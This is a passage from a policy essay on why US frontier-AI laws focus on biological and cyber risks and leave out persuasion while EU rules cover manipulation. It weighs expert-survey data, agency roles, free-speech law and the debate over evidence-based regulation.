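| 2024 | US framework for screening synthetic DNA | early planning trials in biology find little or no effect |
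| June and July 2025 | US testing centre focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks; EU publishes its Code of Practice | — |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | — |
| November 2025 | — | Anthropic describes the GTG-1002 espionage campaign |
| February 2026 | — | the Active Site trial finds no clear uplift |
| Spring 2026 and after | New York, then Illinois, adopt nearly the same definition as California | a model finishes AISI's 32-step cyber range for the first time |

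Officials named cyberattacks as a risk two years before Anthropic described GTG-1002, but they had some evidence by the time California acted. Bommasani and colleagues cite OpenAI's report of "medium" cyber risk in February 2025 and Google's warning that its next versions of Gemini might be able to help significantly with high-impact attacks. Both were based on the developers' own tests of what the models could do, not on what criminals had done with them.

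New York and Illinois could then have used the new evidence about real attacks, but they kept a definition that probably doesn't cover GTG-1002. If they had been following the evidence, they would presumably have extended the cyber clause to attacks with a person in charge. More likely, both states wanted to match California. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that states align their rules to reduce the burden on developers.

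Legislators had good reason not to relax the rules because of the Active Site biology trial, which was too small to settle the question. Still, neither its weak result nor the strong evidence of cyber misuse changed the definition.

Official testing has followed the evidence more closely. As models solved AISI's older cyber tests, the institute built harder ones. It doesn't need a new law to do this, and a test that every model passes is no longer useful.

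### The size of the worst outcome

A deliberate epidemic could kill millions of people, so a government might reasonably act even if the chance of one is small. The state laws fit this explanation because they apply only to catastrophic risks.

A survey led by MIT researchers gives an idea of how specialists compare the worst outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm. The highest, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

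The experts estimated a 21.0% chance that weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody added new safeguards, and a 12.8% chance that false information would. But they expected the two risks to be almost equally severe on average, at 3.49 and 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5. The higher chance of catastrophe despite similar average severity supports the explanation based on worst outcomes.

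The categories match the three risks poorly, though. The survey combines biological weapons with cyberattacks, so it can't show which of them worried the experts more. "False information" means falsehoods that AI spreads by accident. Deliberate campaigns belong to another category, disinformation and influence, which 22.1% of experts placed among their top three concerns, compared with 26.8% for weapons and cyberattacks. If the 214 experts who completed all three rounds answered this question, the margin of error on that gap would be about 8 points, so the two shares could easily be equal. Persuasion is also part of a broader category, dangerous capabilities, which the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe.

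The percentages deserve caution because the participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered to take part. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The survey is also not an independent check on the views of Casper and Chin, whose analyses of AI policy appear earlier. Both are among its nearly 190 authors, many of whom also sat on the panel.

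MIT's results summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri and colleagues), concludes that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable. That conclusion depends on taking the percentages literally. The paper cites American guidelines for dams, but engineers can inspect a dam and study past failures, and nobody can do the same for an AI catastrophe that has never happened. The paper also describes its figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

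Fear of catastrophe also doesn't explain which severe risks the laws leave out. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even if governments and companies took practical precautions, the experts put the chance at 12% for environmental harm, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks, yet the American frontier laws don't list environmental harm.

### Existing weapons and security agencies

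Governments already employ people to work on weapons and hacking, and a risk that already has specialists, laboratories and a budget is easier to add to an official programme. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced its new AI testing centre in 2025, it listed the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies among the bodies that would help develop and run the tests.

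This explanation also accounts for why the centre assesses only foreign influence. American intelligence agencies already look for foreign influence, but no one on the department's list is responsible for finding out whether an American chatbot is changing American voters' minds.

But these agencies' influence on the list is inferred from who took part. Officials may have chosen the risks first and then asked the relevant agencies to help. The explanation also fits other governments poorly. Britain's AISI concentrates on security but still runs some of the largest persuasion experiments, and California, which has no defence department, chose much the same risks as the federal government.

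### Legal protection of speech

The US Constitution strongly protects political argument from government restrictions, so a law against persuasive chatbots would probably be challenged in court. Helping to build a biological weapon has no such protection.

Politics may also help explain why the testing centre does so little on persuasion. In the announcement of the centre, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He didn't mention persuasion, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that officials would have struggled to win his support for tests of political messages.

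But the complaint can't explain decisions by earlier governments. President Biden's 2023 order also left persuasion out of its definition of dangerous models, even though his administration was much more willing to regulate AI. Many states restrict deepfakes of election candidates, so American legislators don't always avoid regulating political speech.

A duty to study persuasion would also be easier to defend than a ban. California already makes developers assess how their models might contribute to a biological attack. Requiring them to run a survey experiment on persuasion too wouldn't restrict what anyone can say, although a company might object to being forced to publish the results. Concern about speech is a good explanation for why no American frontier law bans persuasive AI, but a weaker one for why none requires developers to assess it.

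### Thresholds that officials can test

Lawmakers need to specify when a duty applies, and deaths are easier to count than damage to democracy. In their survey, Saeri and colleagues could define a physical catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths, but for democracy they had to use descriptions such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". They concede that a lasting dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, so the levels may not be equivalent across the two kinds of harm.

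A regulator would have the same trouble deciding whether a chatbot had caused a "catastrophic" amount of persuasion. If the chatbot moved an election's margin by 0.15 points, that could change the government in one country but not in another.

Researchers can measure a model's ability to persuade within a few weeks, and a legislator could set a limit on how far it may outperform a human writer. OpenAI did something similar when it rated GPT-4o. By contrast, California's law refers to "expert-level" help with a biological weapon, which is extremely hard to test without an expensive trial on a safe substitute. If ease of testing decided which risks the law covered, biological risk would be the first left out.

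### Developers' own priorities

Much of what officials know about frontier models comes from the companies that build them. Bommasani and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI and Anthropic to show that the evidence on weapons had grown. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

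The reasoning risks being circular when a company takes a precaution because it is uncertain and officials then cite that precaution as evidence of danger. This case isn't entirely circular, because Anthropic also had evidence from its planning trials, but a reader of the California report could easily take the new safeguards as stronger proof than they were.

Developers also affect what officials don't see. Bommasani and colleagues report OpenAI's risk ratings from February 2025 for CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and model autonomy. They leave out the rating for persuasion, which OpenAI was also tracking at the time. OpenAI dropped that category two months later, so its subsequent reports under the framework gave officials even less reason to think about persuasion.

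It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because officials and companies may have listened to the same experts. The order of events also suggests that officials did not simply copy the industry's list of risks. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion two months after the Biden order had left it out, and the EU still covered persuasion after OpenAI had dropped it.

### Why Europe covers manipulation

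American and European officials could read the same studies of AI persuasion, but only the Europeans wrote rules about it for general-purpose models. The research therefore can't explain why the rules differ. Nor can anything else that was much the same for both, such as how bad the worst outcome would be or how hard it is to define a threshold.

The table rates how well each explanation accounts for the three main facts. The ratings involve a lot of inference, because neither the Commerce Department's announcement nor California's law explains why it leaves out persuasion.

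| Explanation | US laws name biological weapons | US frontier laws omit persuasion | EU rules include manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of evidence | no | no | no |
| Size of the worst outcome | yes | partly | no |
| Existing agencies | partly | partly | unclear |
| Protection of speech | no | partly | partly |
| Testable thresholds | no | partly | no |
| Developers' priorities | partly | partly | no |

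No single explanation accounts for all three facts. The size of the worst outcome is probably the best explanation for biology. For persuasion, American law and politics seem more important, since they are among the few listed factors that clearly differ between the United States and Europe.

Legal protection for speech can't fully explain the difference, because European countries protect speech too. The EU's ban doesn't cover open, truthful argument, and American states could have written a similarly limited ban.

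Europe may also cover manipulation simply because it regulates AI more broadly. Casper and colleagues checked which governments had adopted their 15 measures for producing evidence, such as incident reports and outside risk assessments. In February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part. The United States had adopted one in full, a government AI institute, and had proposed partial versions of two others. A government that requires such broad documentation can include manipulation without having a specific reason to regulate persuasion.

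The dates support this. The EU passed the AI Act, which contains the ban on manipulative AI, in March 2024, before any of the largest persuasion experiments came out. The Code of Practice followed in July 2025, before the election study in *Nature* and the comparison with champion debaters. Most of the better evidence on persuasion didn't exist yet, so the Europeans were acting as a precaution, much as American officials did on biology.

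### The evidence dilemma

Whether governments *should* wait for better evidence is a separate question. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early can get stuck with rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The 2025 edition of their report, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, also said that a sudden leap in capability could make it impossible to reduce the risk in time.

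In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, writing that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had also objected to the bill in an open letter to him, saying there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a less strict bill that deals with the same kind of danger.

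There was more evidence by then, but most of it was still about capability, and no model had caused mass casualties. The new law also demanded less of developers. Both changes probably helped, though outsiders cannot tell which mattered more to him.

### The argument over evidence-based policy

Casper and colleagues think calls for evidence can be damaging. They object to a 2024 article in which Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments make major policy commitments. They argue that this approach neglects harms that are hard to measure and gives companies an excuse for delay.

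The paper illustrates the danger of delay with three unlabelled quotations, whose sources the reader has to guess. One comes from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against climate action and one from Lofgren's letter about AI. The quotations are strikingly similar, but that proves little, because people who are stalling and people who are right to want more evidence use the same words.

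They also point out that five of the 17 researchers had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and that the original article didn't disclose those ties. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but didn't list them. Readers should have been told about the ties, though the ties don't make the argument wrong.

The most useful part of their paper is its distinction between *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and *process* rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. They argue that it is not a good reason to postpone a process rule, because process rules can produce the missing evidence and cost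 much less.

A simple calculation shows why cost matters. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss $L$ and a rule would prevent a share $r$ of it. If the rule costs $C$, it is worth having when the probability $p$ of the disaster satisfies

$$p>\frac{C}{r\times L}$$

Somebody could sensibly support reporting rules and oppose restrictions on the same evidence. In a hypothetical case, a disaster would cost $100 billion. A restriction that costs $5 billion and prevents a tenth of the loss is worthwhile only if the disaster is more than 50% likely. A reporting rule that costs $100 million and prevents a hundredth of the loss is worthwhile if the disaster is more than 10% likely.

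The argument for process rules is weakest in assuming that somebody will act on the reports. By the same calculation, a reporting rule that prevented only a thousandth of the loss wouldn't be worth its cost even if the disaster were certain. Casper and colleagues answer that lawyers often advise companies not to write about dangers in their products, because the documents could be used against them in court. If the law requires the documents and lets courts and the public examine them, companies have a reason to deal with the dangers they describe. This seems plausible, but only if the regulator checks the reports, since a company could otherwise fill them with vague reassurance.

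They also reply to two likely objections. The first is that their 15 measures would burden developers. They answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding ones. This answer works well for the largest companies but less well for smaller ones, which the rules would have to exempt. The second objection is that reporting rules lead to stricter ones. They answer that this would happen only if policymakers concluded from the reports that stricter rules were necessary, and that it would be strange to keep information from a democracy for that reason.

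The California report appeared four months after their paper. In it, Bommasani and colleagues also recommend more transparency, outside testing, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful incidents. They too discuss tobacco and oil companies, but say they aren't accusing AI companies of the same motives. The two groups now hardly disagree about process rules.

Bommasani and colleagues also count historical comparisons, simulations and scientific reasoning as evidence. They argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great harm. They are right that governments needn't wait for a disaster, but the comparison works better for the consequences of a biological attack than for AI's part in one. Everybody agrees that a deadly epidemic would be terrible, but people disagree about how much a chatbot would help someone start one, and no theory of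 that is as reliable as nuclear physics.

A definition this broad also makes it harder to test whether governments follow the evidence. Almost any serious worry has a simulation or a historical parallel behind it, so almost any rule could count as evidence-based. Bommasani and colleagues partly guard against this by asking policymakers to focus on *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. This is close to what uplift trials measure. Casper and colleagues reply that estimates of future marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative. That is a good reason not to demand certainty, but a government that wants to restrict what a model may do still needs some estimate of how much risk the model adds.
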